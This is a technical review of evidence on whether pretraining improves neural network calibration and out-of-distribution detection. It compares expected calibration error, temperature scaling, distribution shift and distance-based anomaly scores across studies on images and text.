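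Such small differences also depend on the number of groups used to compute ECE. After temperature scaling, the more accurate BiT networks had higher ECEs than the less accurate ones for some numbers of groups and lower ECEs for others.

Differences in calibration also matter less in practice than differences in accuracy. Minderer and colleagues calculated the cost of using a classifier whose least confident answers go to a person for review, as might happen in medical diagnosis. The network with longer pretraining had a lower cost in most of the cases they considered, despite its higher ECE.

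### Other comparisons on ImageNet

Two other studies compared networks trained only on ImageNet with networks first pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, did this for two sizes of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and for Swin, a type of transformer. They did not use temperature scaling. The results are in percent:

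| Network | Accuracy, ImageNet only → pretrained | ECE, ImageNet only → pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.7 → 85.5 | 3.3 → 2.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.2 → 86.3 | 3.9 → 2.3 |
| Swin-B | 83.1 → 84.8 | 5.1 → 8.5 |

Pretraining improved accuracy by about two points in every case, but improved calibration only for ConvNeXt. Without temperature scaling, it's impossible to tell how much of each change came from a shift in average confidence.

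In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 523 ImageNet classifiers, including pairs that differed only in whether they had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's probabilities, improved ECE more than this pretraining did. The best-calibrated models were a group of ViTs, some of which had never been pretrained, so good calibration on ImageNet doesn't require pretraining. Pretraining doesn't guarantee it either, since other ViTs trained on similar amounts of data were worse calibrated.

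### Architecture or training recipe?

Minderer and colleagues concluded that neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the differences in calibration between model families. Because ViT and MLP-Mixer, which don't use convolutions, were among the best calibrated, the researchers suggested that architecture plays a major role, perhaps specifically the absence of convolutions. They did not test this directly, and the families also differed in how they were trained.

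Pinto and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that convolutions cause poor calibration. Among networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the convolutional network ConvNeXt had an ECE of 2.3% to 2.9% before temperature scaling, between those of two transformers, ViT (1.4% to 1.8%) and Swin (5.5% to 8.4%).

How test images are prepared can affect calibration more than pretraining does. When Pinto and colleagues resized and cropped the images as recommended for each network, instead of using one standard procedure, the ECE of the smallest BiT network fell from 3.5% to 1.6% and its accuracy rose from 74% to 80%.

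Minderer and colleagues also tested their networks on corrupted images, new photographs and drawings. Calibration generally got worse as the images moved further from the training data, but it worsened more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer. Larger networks tended to be better calibrated under strong shifts, although they tended to be worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images. The networks with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet generally also had the best combinations on the shifted datasets.

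### Why did the 2019 study find such a large gain?

One possible explanation is the size of the task's dataset, since ImageNet has more than 25 times as many training images as CIFAR. A network trained on fewer images is more likely to be overconfident, so pretraining has more overconfidence to correct. None of the studies discussed here tested this by comparing pretrained and scratch-trained networks on increasingly large subsets of one dataset.

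Another possible explanation is that the baselines differed. Hendrycks and colleagues compared pretraining with no pretraining, whereas Minderer and colleagues mostly compared different amounts of it. The BiT networks pretrained only on ImageNet provide a partial test of this explanation. They saw no outside images but were still about as well calibrated as the others. However, they had seen over a million images from the task itself, so the result may not apply to CIFAR.

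The remaining explanation is that pretraining mostly removed average overconfidence. The 2019 study has no temperature-scaled baseline for testing this, but Guo and colleagues' CIFAR results suggest that temperature scaling could have achieved most of the gain.

Pretrained classifiers can still become overconfident when they are fine-tuned with the ordinary training objective. Cui, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction* (2023) that this objective pushes a network towards 100% confidence in every label, even for blurred or ambiguous pictures. They used CLIP to identify difficult training images and penalised another network for being too confident about them. On ImageNet, this lowered the ECE of a ResNet-34 by 3.7 points and raised its accuracy by 0.55 points. A pretrained network can therefore improve another network's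 calibration without supplying its starting weights.

### Does a gain remain after recalibration?

The most direct evidence comes from Roschewitz and colleagues, who applied the same corrections to fine-tuned networks and networks trained from scratch. Their eight tasks included classifying chest X-rays, tissue samples and wildlife photographs. The training sets with listed sizes had about 35,000 to 272,000 images, and most were larger than CIFAR and all were smaller than ImageNet. They report that the fine-tuned networks were better calibrated on in-distribution data whichever correction they used. A ViT that started from DINOv2 weights was also better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch, so network size does not explain the gain.

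This is good evidence that recalibration doesn't always remove the benefit of pretraining, but the size of the remaining benefit is uncertain. For the main comparison, the researchers recalibrated the scratch-trained networks with a method that also uses unrelated pictures of textures. They found that using such pictures improves calibration under shift but sometimes worsens it on familiar data, so the method may have put the scratch-trained networks at a disadvantage on familiar images. The fine-tuned networks were also more accurate, and the study does not compare networks of equal accuracy.

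Pretraining can still improve calibration after temperature scaling because it might correct overconfidence about some kinds of image and underconfidence about others, which a single temperature cannot do. Temperature scaling can even increase ECE, as Galil and colleagues observed in some networks. They explain that the method chooses the temperature with the best log probability, which isn't always the one with the lowest ECE.

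On the other hand, Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling, besides correcting average confidence, usually made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is possible because changing the temperature can change which of two images gets the higher confidence, even though it never changes the top class for either image. For example, an image with scores of 1, 0 and −9 has a confidence of 0.73, and an image with scores of 1.4, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.67. With a temperature of 0.5, these confidences become 0.88 and 0.89, so the order reverses.

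### When held-out data are scarce

Temperature scaling needs enough held-out examples to estimate how accurate the network is. In the simple case where every prediction has the same confidence, the best temperature sets that confidence equal to the accuracy on the held-out examples. If the true accuracy is $a$ and there are $n$ examples, the typical error of this estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

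For a network with 90% accuracy, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 8 points with 14 examples, 3 points with 100 and 0.9 points with 1,000. With 14 examples, the network also has a 23% chance of getting them all right, in which case temperature scaling makes it completely certain of every prediction.

In the 2019 study, pretraining lowered the unsquared calibration error by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.8 points on CIFAR-100. A temperature fitted on 300 examples would have a typical error of about 1.7 points, as large as the CIFAR-10 gain. CIFAR is large enough to set aside several thousand images for fitting the temperature, but a task with a few hundred labelled examples is not. Pretraining is therefore most likely to improve calibration beyond what temperature scaling can achieve when the task has very little data.

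*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) tested a fine-tuned text classifier on training sets of different sizes. The smallest, 5% of the data, left only 14 examples for fitting several temperatures. More data did not steadily improve calibration. The expected calibration error was highest, at 9.6%, with 10% of the data and lowest, at 4.1%, with 20%, but these differences were about as large as those between repeated runs. The classifier was overconfident throughout, by 4.8 points with 5% of the data and 6.6 points with all of it.

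A simpler classifier, based on counts of short word sequences, had an ECE of 12.3% with 5% of the data and 15.9% with all of it. The fine-tuned network was better calibrated with all the data, but the two classifiers differ in design as well as pretraining. Isolating the effect of pretraining would require training the same text network from random weights at each dataset size and recalibrating both versions with the same held-out examples.

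## Does the calibration gain hold when the data change?

Temperature scaling adjusts a network's confidence using held-out examples that resemble the training data. On similar data, it can often give a network trained from scratch much of the calibration that pretraining would. If the data later change, the adjustment may be too weak or may even move confidence in the wrong direction, so pretraining has more room to help.

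### BERT and RoBERTa on text from new sources

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, made an early comparison on text. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a similar network with longer pretraining on more text, on three tasks. Each task had a familiar test set and one from a different source:

- **Sentence comparison.** The network decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The shifted test, MNLI, covers kinds of writing that the training set lacks.
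- **Paraphrase detection.** The training set contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the shifted test contains pairs of tweets.
- **Sentence completion.** The network picks the most plausible of four continuations. The shifted test, HellaSWAG, contains examples that exploit the biases of pretrained networks.

The baselines were two older designs, DA and ESIM. The table gives each network's ECE in percent, before temperature scaling, with its accuracy in brackets:

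| Test data | DA | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence comparison, familiar | 1.0 (84.6) | 1.3 (88.3) | 2.5 (90.0) | 1.9 (91.2) |
| Sentence comparison, shifted | 8.8 (57.1) | 12.8 (60.9) | 7.0 (73.5) | 3.6 (78.8) |
| Paraphrases, familiar | 3.4 (85.9) | 3.7 (87.8) | 2.7 (90.3) | 2.3 (91.1) |
| Paraphrases, shifted | 9.8 (83.4) | 8.4 (84.0) | 8.5 (87.6) | 9.6 (86.7) |
| Completion, familiar | 6.0 (46.8) | 7.0 (52.1) | 2.5 (79.4) | 1.8 (82.5) |
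| Completion, shifted | 40.4 (32.5) | 19.6 (32.1) | 12.6 (34.5) | 11.9 (41.7) |

On the shifted sentence comparisons, RoBERTa's ECE was less than a third of ESIM's, but RoBERTa was also 18 points more accurate, so it made fewer errors on which it could be overconfident. The comparison is cleaner on HellaSWAG, where BERT and ESIM were almost equally accurate and BERT's ECE was still 7 points lower. BERT's accuracy had also fallen by 45 points, compared with ESIM's 20. On tweets, the pretrained networks were about three points more accurate than the older ones but no better calibrated.

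The baselines, DA and ESIM, differ from BERT and RoBERTa in size as well as pretraining. DA has 382,000 weights and ESIM has 4 million, while BERT and RoBERTa have 110 million each. The baselines also had some pretraining, because they use GloVe vectors, which are numerical descriptions of words learned from a large text collection.

Desai and Durrett applied temperature scaling only to the pretrained networks, so we don't know whether a recalibrated ESIM would have matched them. For RoBERTa, a temperature fitted on text like the training data reduced the ECE on MNLI from 3.6% to 1.5%, but on HellaSWAG only from 11.9% to 11.2%. The best temperature was 1.10 for completion examples like those in training and 2.77 for HellaSWAG.

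### Eight image tasks with real shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues made a much larger comparison, training 420 image classifiers for eight tasks. Each task has a shift that could occur in practice:

| Task | Classes | Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (Living17) | 17 | some kinds of each animal | other kinds of the same animals |
| Animals and objects (Entity30) | 30 | some subtypes of each class | other subtypes |
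| Tumours in tissue samples | 2 | three hospitals | two hospitals with different staining |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | one hospital collection | another collection |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | one large collection | two collections from other countries |
| Breast density | 4 | one type of scanner | mainly other scanners |
| Wildlife cameras | 182 | some locations | other locations |
| Everyday things (DomainNet) | 345 | photographs | clip art, infographics, paintings and drawings |

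For every task they trained six designs from random weights, including ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a ViT. They also fine-tuned four pretrained networks: DINOv2; CLIP and SigLIP, which both learned from image-text pairs; and MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images. For the four medical tasks they added a fifth, BiomedCLIP, pretrained on biomedical images and their captions. Training each network separately with five objectives gave 240 classifiers trained from scratch and 180 fine-tuned ones.

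The fine-tuned classifiers were substantially better calibrated under shift. The difference was clearest in the Brier score, which also reflects accuracy, but it appeared in the ECE too. Roschewitz and colleagues show the gap in charts and give no average figure.

The networks trained from scratch were a strong baseline on shifted data. Recalibrating them with texture images was among the best methods on that data, although it may have hurt them on familiar data.

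Adding texture pictures to the data used for temperature scaling can improve calibration under shift. The researchers add about one texture picture for every ten held-out images from the task, label it with equal probabilities for all the classes, and fit a single temperature to the whole set. A network that is confident about textures now has a high loss on them, so the best temperature rises and confidence falls on every image. Networks are usually overconfident under shift, so this tends to bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. Using a single temperature worked at least as well as a more elaborate version that computes a separate temperature for each image.

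### Could something other than pretraining explain the gain?

The pretrained networks were generally large, while some of those trained from scratch were small. Size probably doesn't explain the pretrained networks' better calibration, because among the networks trained from scratch, calibration tended to get worse with size. A comparison under shift of two equal-sized ViTs, one started from DINOv2 weights and one from random weights, also suggests that size isn't the explanation.

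But that comparison uses a weak baseline, since ViTs are hard to train from scratch on datasets of this size. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained several designs from scratch on the 17 animal classes. On familiar kinds of animal, their ViT reached 79.8% accuracy with an ECE of 11.4%, while a ResNet-50 reached 89.2% with an ECE of 4.5%. Some of the advantage of starting from DINOv2 may therefore arise because ViTs train badly without pretraining. The weak ViT baseline can't explain the whole result, though, because the main comparison averages over all six designs.

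A bigger problem is that the fine-tuned classifiers were more accurate under shift too, and the comparison doesn't adjust for that. Roschewitz and colleagues also kept the version of each scratch-trained network with the highest balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) on held-out data, which can favour overconfident versions.

### Recalibration and ensembles still help

Recalibration still helped classifiers that were fine-tuned from pretrained weights. Fitting a temperature with texture images significantly improved their calibration under shift, and on six of the eight tasks it gave the best calibration averaged over familiar and shifted data. After recalibration, none of the special training objectives consistently beat the ordinary one.

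An ensemble combines several networks by averaging their probabilities. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three randomly chosen classifiers were better calibrated under shift than their members, regardless of the recalibration method. Ensembles of fine-tuned classifiers were much better calibrated than ensembles of classifiers trained from scratch. Fine-tuning the members, recalibrating each one and then averaging their probabilities gave the best results in the study.

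Disagreement between an ensemble's members can explain why averaging helps. Suppose three classifiers each choose between "cat" and "dog" with 90% confidence. If they all choose "cat", the ensemble's confidence is also 90%. If one chooses "dog", the ensemble's confidence in "cat" drops to 63%. Members tend to disagree more on unfamiliar images, so the ensemble becomes less confident where its accuracy is lower, even if no single member does.

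Recalibrating each ensemble member before averaging worked better under shift, while recalibrating the finished ensemble worked better on familiar data. Texture pictures, which had helped single classifiers, often made ensembles worse. Averaging and texture pictures each lower confidence, so together they may lower it too much.

### Larger networks and more pretraining images

Minderer and colleagues found that extra pretraining data had little consistent effect on calibration on ordinary ImageNet images. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer benefit when the test images differed in kind from the training images. The team fine-tuned 100 pretrained networks with between 3 million and 600 million weights, using more than 120,000 hours of processor time. Their four main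 datasets each contain images in several styles or from several sources. In PACS, for example, the networks trained on cartoons, photographs and sketches of seven classes, then classified artworks of the same classes.

Larger networks generally had lower ECEs on the unseen style. On PACS, the ECE fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of weights. Among ConvNeXts and ViTs of the same design, pretraining on more images, from 1.4 million to about 14 million, led to better calibration under shift. VGG and MLP-Mixer were among the exceptions to the general pattern, and fine-tuned EfficientNets were poorly calibrated on the shifted data.

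Much of this improvement could come from accuracy. On PACS, accuracy on the unseen style was 88.1% for a ResNet-50 and 96.7% for the best network. A classifier that was always 100% confident would have an ECE of 11.9% at the first accuracy and 3.3% at the second. Naganuma and colleagues warn that ECE can mislead at low accuracy, but they don't adjust it for accuracy. They also trained no networks from scratch, so their results show which kinds of pretraining work better but don't measure the total effect of pretraining.

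They kept CLIP out of their main results because its pretraining images include some like the sketches in DomainNet. Roschewitz and colleagues tested CLIP on those sketches. Moving from photographs to sketches is a smaller change for a network that has already learned from many sketches than for one that has seen only photographs. A user still benefits, but the gain may not carry over to kinds of images missing from the pretraining set.

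### When two errors cancel

A falling ECE under shift doesn't always mean that a network responds well to the shift. Let $g$ be a network's average confidence minus its accuracy, so a positive $g$ means overconfidence. If a shift lowers accuracy by $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ and average confidence by $\Delta_{\text{conf}}$, then

$$g_{\text{shifted}} = g_{\text{familiar}} + \Delta_{\text{acc}} - \Delta_{\text{conf}}$$

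When the data shift, confidence usually falls by less than accuracy, so $g$ rises. This makes an overconfident network more overconfident, but it brings an underconfident network's $g$ closer to zero if the shift isn't too large.

Take two networks that choose between two classes. Both are right 90% of the time on familiar images and 70% of the time on shifted ones, and both lose 8 points of confidence under the shift. They differ only in how confident they are to begin with. For simplicity, each gives all the images in a test set the same confidence, so its ECE is the size of $g$. The values are in percent:

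| Network | Test data | Accuracy | Confidence | $g$ | Confidence after temperature scaling | $g$ after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | familiar | 90 | 80 | −10 | 90 | 0 |
| | shifted | 70 | 72 | +2 | 82 | +12 |
| Overconfident | familiar | 90 | 95 | +5 | 90 | 0 |
| | shifted | 70 | 87 | +17 | 81 | +11 |

Before temperature scaling, the shift reduces the underconfident network's ECE from 10% to 2% and raises the overconfident network's from 5% to 17%, although their confidence falls by the same amount. Temperature scaling removes this apparent difference. The underconfident network needs a temperature of 0.63, which sharpens its probabilities. This makes it perfectly calibrated on familiar images but raises its ECE on shifted ones from 2% to 12%. The overconfident network needs a temperature of 1.34, which lowers its confidence and improves its calibration on both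 familiar and shifted images.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the first pattern in real networks. They tested three newer designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, and three older ones, ResNet-50, ViT and Swin. The newer networks were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 9.4%, while ViT was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and ViT's to 2.1%.

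The next test used ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure. The newer networks' expected calibration errors (ECEs) fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older networks' rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. On corrupted images, the newer networks' ECEs also fell as the damage increased, even though these networks made more mistakes.

Temperature scaling sometimes made calibration worse, as in the example. At the two most severe levels of image corruption, it raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, a much harder set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. It improved calibration for ResNet-50 and ViT on both sets, though less on ImageNet-A.

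Cancelling errors don't fully explain the newer networks' results. Hekler and colleagues report that these networks moved less towards overconfidence under shift than the older ones did and, after recalibration, had lower ECEs even under severe shifts. But this isn't a comparison of pretraining with training from scratch. All three newer networks had extra pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, but so did the older ViT. The newer networks also had different designs and stronger regularisation, and the researchers didn't separate these influences.

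Underconfidence also varies between models of the same design. Pinto and colleagues had measured an ECE of only 2.9% for a similarly pretrained ConvNeXt of the same size.

The unusual pattern disappeared when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT, ViT and ResNet on about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images. Calibration error rose along with classification error for every network, though ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE under corruption. The researchers attribute the ImageNet results mainly to how the newer networks were trained, particularly their pretraining on vast amounts of similar data. An engineer who fine-tunes the same networks on a small specialised dataset should not expect a shift to improve calibration.

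Methods that lower confidence during training can produce the same cancellation. Desai and Durrett fine-tuned RoBERTa with label smoothing, using a target of 90% for the correct answer. Its ECE fell from 11.9% to 2.1% on HellaSWAG but rose from 1.8% to 8.8% on familiar completion examples. Without recalibration, Roschewitz and colleagues got their best results under shift by combining label smoothing with a penalty on confident predictions, but this also often worsened calibration on familiar data. Such methods are useful if an engineer expects a shift of a certain size, but they don't help a network detect whether a shift has occurred.

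### New kinds of a known class

In some shifts, the images look ordinary but show new subtypes of a familiar class. A network that learned "bear" from two species may be given a third, for which "bear" is still the right answer. Su and colleagues studied this case with 25 broad classes, such as bird, fungus and vehicle. They trained networks on 383 subtypes of these classes and tested them on other images of the same subtypes and on images of 3,872 new subtypes.

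A ResNet-50 trained from scratch was right 91.0% of the time on familiar subtypes and 60.7% on new ones. Its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%, so its ECE rose by 19.2 points, from 2.5% to 21.7%. Temperature scaling, fitted on familiar subtypes, reduced the rise to 16.4 points.

Su and colleagues corrupted images of familiar subtypes with blur and noise until accuracy had fallen as much as it did on new subtypes. Confidence fell by an average of 18.6 points on the corrupted images, compared with 10.8 on the new subtypes. Good calibration on corrupted images may therefore be weak evidence of good calibration on new subtypes of a known class.

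To test pretraining, the researchers took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, froze it and trained a new last layer for the 25 classes. These are the changes from familiar to new subtypes, in percentage points:

| | From scratch | Pretrained and frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | 30.3 | 28.0 |
| Fall in confidence | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Rise in ECE | 19.2 | 12.8 |

Pretraining removed only a third of the extra calibration error under shift. Compared with training from scratch, accuracy fell by 2.3 points less and confidence fell by 3.3 points more, so over half of the improvement came from the larger drop in confidence. Unlike the gains in most of the evidence on calibration under shift, this one is not mainly a by-product of higher accuracy.

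The result comes from one pair of networks, and the pretraining data are unusually close to the task. The 383 familiar subtypes are ImageNet classes, so the pretrained network had already learned to tell them apart, while the other network had learned only the 25 broad classes. On smaller datasets, Su and colleagues tested whether learning the subtypes first helps without any outside images. For ResNet-50, learning them first changed the rise in ECE by less than half a point. The hundreds of other ImageNet classes may therefore have mattered more than the subtypes, although the researchers didn't run this test on the 25-class task.

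Calibration also held up better for classes with more variety in the training set. The network trained from scratch saw 117 kinds of dog in training, and its ECE on new kinds was 2.2%. It saw only three kinds of big cat, and on new kinds its accuracy was 5.3% and its ECE was 81%. In a controlled test, increasing the number of subtypes per class from one to four without adding images reduced the rise in ECE from 30.6 to 22.6 points. A broad pretraining set might supply similar variety.

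### Satellite images

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining on images close to the task is the safest choice for classifying satellite and aerial photographs. They compared eight encoders (networks without their last layer) pretrained on such images with seven general-purpose ones pretrained on ordinary photographs and one made of random filters with no pretraining. They froze every encoder, trained a linear classifier on top for each of four tasks, and corrupted the test images with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities.

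On clean images the two pretrained groups were almost equal, with average accuracies of 84.7% for the satellite encoders and 83.9% for the general-purpose ones. The table compares their ECEs, in percent, on clean images and at the middle severity:

| Test images | Satellite pretraining | General-purpose pretraining | Random filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Cloud | 40 | 24 | 65 |
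| Sensor noise | 69 | 43 | 92 |
| Motion blur | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The satellite encoders were worse calibrated than the general-purpose ones for all three corruptions at all five severities. Lower accuracy doesn't explain much of this gap, since the satellite group was only slightly less accurate under corruption. Both groups did much better than the random filters under cloud and noise. This doesn't show how pretraining compares with training from scratch, however, because the random filters were never trained, and their accuracy was about ten points lower even on clean images.

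Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders respond too little to image corruption. They compared each encoder's internal descriptions of clean and corrupted images on a scale where 1 means the images keep the same arrangement relative to one another. The satellite encoders averaged 0.82 and the general-purpose ones 0.61. If the descriptions hardly change, the classifier that uses them would probably stay about as confident. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Panopticon, a satellite encoder pretrained to work with any sensor, also responded little to corruption and yet produced the fewest confident mistakes of this kind.

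The groups differ in design, size and training method as well as in pretraining images, and pretraining probably exposed the general-purpose encoders to more artificial blur and colour changes. One pair shares a design, a large ViT, and has nearly the same clean accuracy. Under medium cloud, the satellite version's ECE was 33% and the general-purpose version's was 21%. But the satellite version was pretrained by self-supervision and the general-purpose version with labels, so the pretraining images may not be the cause of the difference in ECE.

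Standard corrections gave little protection. With temperature scaling fitted on clean images, average ECE under medium cloud stayed at 40% for the satellite encoders and rose from 24% to 25% for the general-purpose encoders. Averaging five linear classifiers helped some encoders, but large errors remained. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that can express uncertainty about the classifier itself, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

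Results on clean test images were also almost no help in choosing an encoder for cloudy ones. Lehmann and colleagues ranked all 16 encoders by ECE on clean images and again under medium cloud. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They didn't fine-tune the encoders themselves, and doing so might change both the size of the errors and the ranking.

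## Does pretraining help a classifier notice inputs of an unknown kind?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means noticing inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes, whereas most tests of calibration under shift use inputs that still belong to one. In Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, pretraining helped mainly with detecting random noise.

Researchers call unknown inputs "far" if they look very different from the known classes, and "near" if they show new classes of similar things. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, noise, textures and photographs of house numbers are far cases. CIFAR-10 images are a near case, because both datasets contain small pictures of animals and vehicles, and some classes are almost the same, such as pickup trucks in CIFAR-100 and trucks in CIFAR-10. By 2021 the best methods had an AUROC of about 99% on house numbers and about 85% on CIFAR-10, so near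 cases leave more room for pretraining to help.

### Why a new class can look familiar

A network only has to learn the features that separate its training classes. If those classes are cats and trucks, telling fur from metal is enough. A fox also has fur, so the network's internal representation $f(x)$ of an input $x$ may be the same for a fox as for a cat. If so, no anomaly score computed from $f$ can tell the two animals apart.

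Pretraining on thousands of classes, many of them animals, makes a network learn finer features, such as the shape of a muzzle or tail. If these features survive fine-tuning, the network can use them to tell the fox from a cat. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) gives a similar explanation: large-scale pretraining makes networks rely less on shortcuts, easy cues that work only for the training task.

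The anomaly score also has to use those features. A network's confidence depends on them only through the last layer, which may give muzzle shape no weight because it doesn't help separate cats from trucks.

### Scoring by distance

A score based on Mahalanobis distance avoids the last layer and measures how far an input's features lie from those of the known classes:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the features $f(x_i)$ just before the last layer.
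2. Average the features of each class $c$ to get its centre $\mu_c$.
3. Compute the covariance $\Sigma$, a table of how much the features vary, and vary together, around their class centres.
4. For a new input, compute the distance to every centre and use the smallest as the anomaly score.

In symbols, with $N$ training images,

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(f(x_i)-\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

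$$d(x) = \min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 9 and 1 within each class, and the nearest centre is at (0, 0). An image at (3, 0) scores 9/9 = 1, while an image at (0, 3) scores 9/1 = 9. Both are three units from the centre, but the second is much more unusual. If the second feature is muzzle shape, which varies little among cats, a fox can get a high anomaly score even though the last layer doesn't use muzzle shape.

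### From 85% to 96%

Fort and colleagues took ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fully fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the unknown data, the AUROC reached 96%, compared with about 85% for the previous best model. That model had a different design and used a different score, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of pretraining alone.

Further results help to separate the causes. All the networks in this table started from ImageNet-21k weights, and the figures are in percent:

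| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, distance | AUROC, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (BiT) | 87.0 | 81.7 | 81.2 |
| ResNet-101, three times as wide (BiT) | 91.6 | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4 | 95.3 | 90.2 |
| ViT | 91.0 | 95.5 | 91.9 |
| ResNet-50 and ViT combined | 91.7 | 96.2 | 92.1 |

The pretrained ResNet-50 scored below the earlier record, so ImageNet-21k pretraining isn't enough for good near detection. Accuracy doesn't explain the ViT's lead, because the larger ResNet was slightly more accurate than the ViT but its detection score was 5 points lower using distance and 8 points lower using confidence. Using distance instead of confidence added about 4 points for the two networks with transformers.

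Fort and colleagues infer that pretraining helps ViT and MLP-Mixer more than it helps BiT. But they report no detection scores for these architectures trained from scratch, and the table would look much the same if ViT and MLP-Mixer were better at detection with or without pretraining.

Labels in the pretraining data also seem to matter. A ViT pretrained by DINO, which uses no labels, scored 88.8% by distance. A ViT pretrained with labels scored 93.1% when the researchers stopped its fine-tuning early enough to match the first network's accuracy of about 89%.

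Pretraining had little room to improve detection of inputs that were very different from the training data. The combined network scored 97.8% on house numbers, slightly below the best earlier methods, and 99.0% on textures. On scenes, which are harder to detect, it scored 94%, compared with 82% for an earlier method.

### The same network from both starts

Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2021), in *OODformer*, trained the same ResNets from random and from ImageNet weights. CIFAR-10 supplied the known classes, and distance was the anomaly score. The table adds DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size as ResNet-50 whose pretraining also used only ImageNet. The figures are in percent:

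| Measure | ResNet-50, from scratch | ResNet-50, pretrained | DeiT-S, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 95.4 | 97.1 | 97.6 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 | 87.5 | 89.9 | 96.6 |
| AUROC, shrunken ImageNet pictures | 90.0 | 94.1 | 96.3 |
| AUROC, scenes (LSUN) | 91.7 | 96.1 | 98.4 |

Pretraining added only 2.4 points in the near case, CIFAR-100, and 2.3 points for both a smaller and a larger ResNet. Some of this gain may come from image size rather than the pretrained weights. Koner and colleagues enlarged the images from 32 to 224 pixels for the pretrained ResNets and report that this improved both accuracy and detection.

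DeiT-S led the pretrained ResNet-50 by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100. A smaller version, DeiT-T, had the same 95.4% accuracy as the ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but its AUROC was 94.4%. Near detection therefore depended more on the transformers' design and pretraining recipe than on whether a ResNet was pretrained. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of design and recipe, because DeiT's pretraining altered the images more heavily.

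A comparison on a far case gives less consistent results. Jouet, Duhart and colleagues (2023), in *Combining pre-trained Vision Transformers and CIDER for Out Of Domain Detection*, used CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the unknown data. Besides confidence, they tried an energy score, which combines the raw scores without turning them into probabilities, and OpenMax, which compares an image's raw scores with those typical of each class. The table gives the AUROC in percent:

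| Network | Confidence, scratch → pretrained | Energy, scratch → pretrained | OpenMax, scratch → pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 77.4 → 84.8 | 80.8 → 82.1 | 85.7 → 95.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 77.6 → 81.5 | 78.0 → 75.4 | 86.3 → 93.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.8 → 83.4 | 77.3 → 72.6 | 90.6 → 94.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 81.5 → 81.5 | 75.6 → 76.6 | 92.5 → 84.6 |

Pretraining improved all three scores for ResNet-18, by 1 to 10 points. For the larger networks, the effect depended on the score, and pretraining made OpenMax 8 points worse for ResNet-101.

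These baselines seem weak. The ResNet-18 trained from scratch scored 77.4% by confidence, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues' scratch-trained network scored 91.8% on the same two datasets. The distance scores are also suspicious. They gave every ResNet an AUROC below 6%, so they ranked nearly every pair of images the wrong way round. Uninformative features would give about 50%, so the scoring may be faulty, although Jouet and colleagues blame the ResNets' features.

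Neither study reports training a baseline from scratch for much longer, as He and colleagues did for object detection. It's unclear how much of these gains would remain if the baseline had as much total training as the pretrained network.

### Are the "unknown" classes really unknown?

Fort and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and treated the CIFAR-10 classes as unknown. But the pretraining data, ImageNet-21k, contains labelled pictures of CIFAR-10 classes such as cats, horses, ships and trucks. The test may therefore measure whether a network can recognise classes from its pretraining, and a new class in real use may not be one of them.

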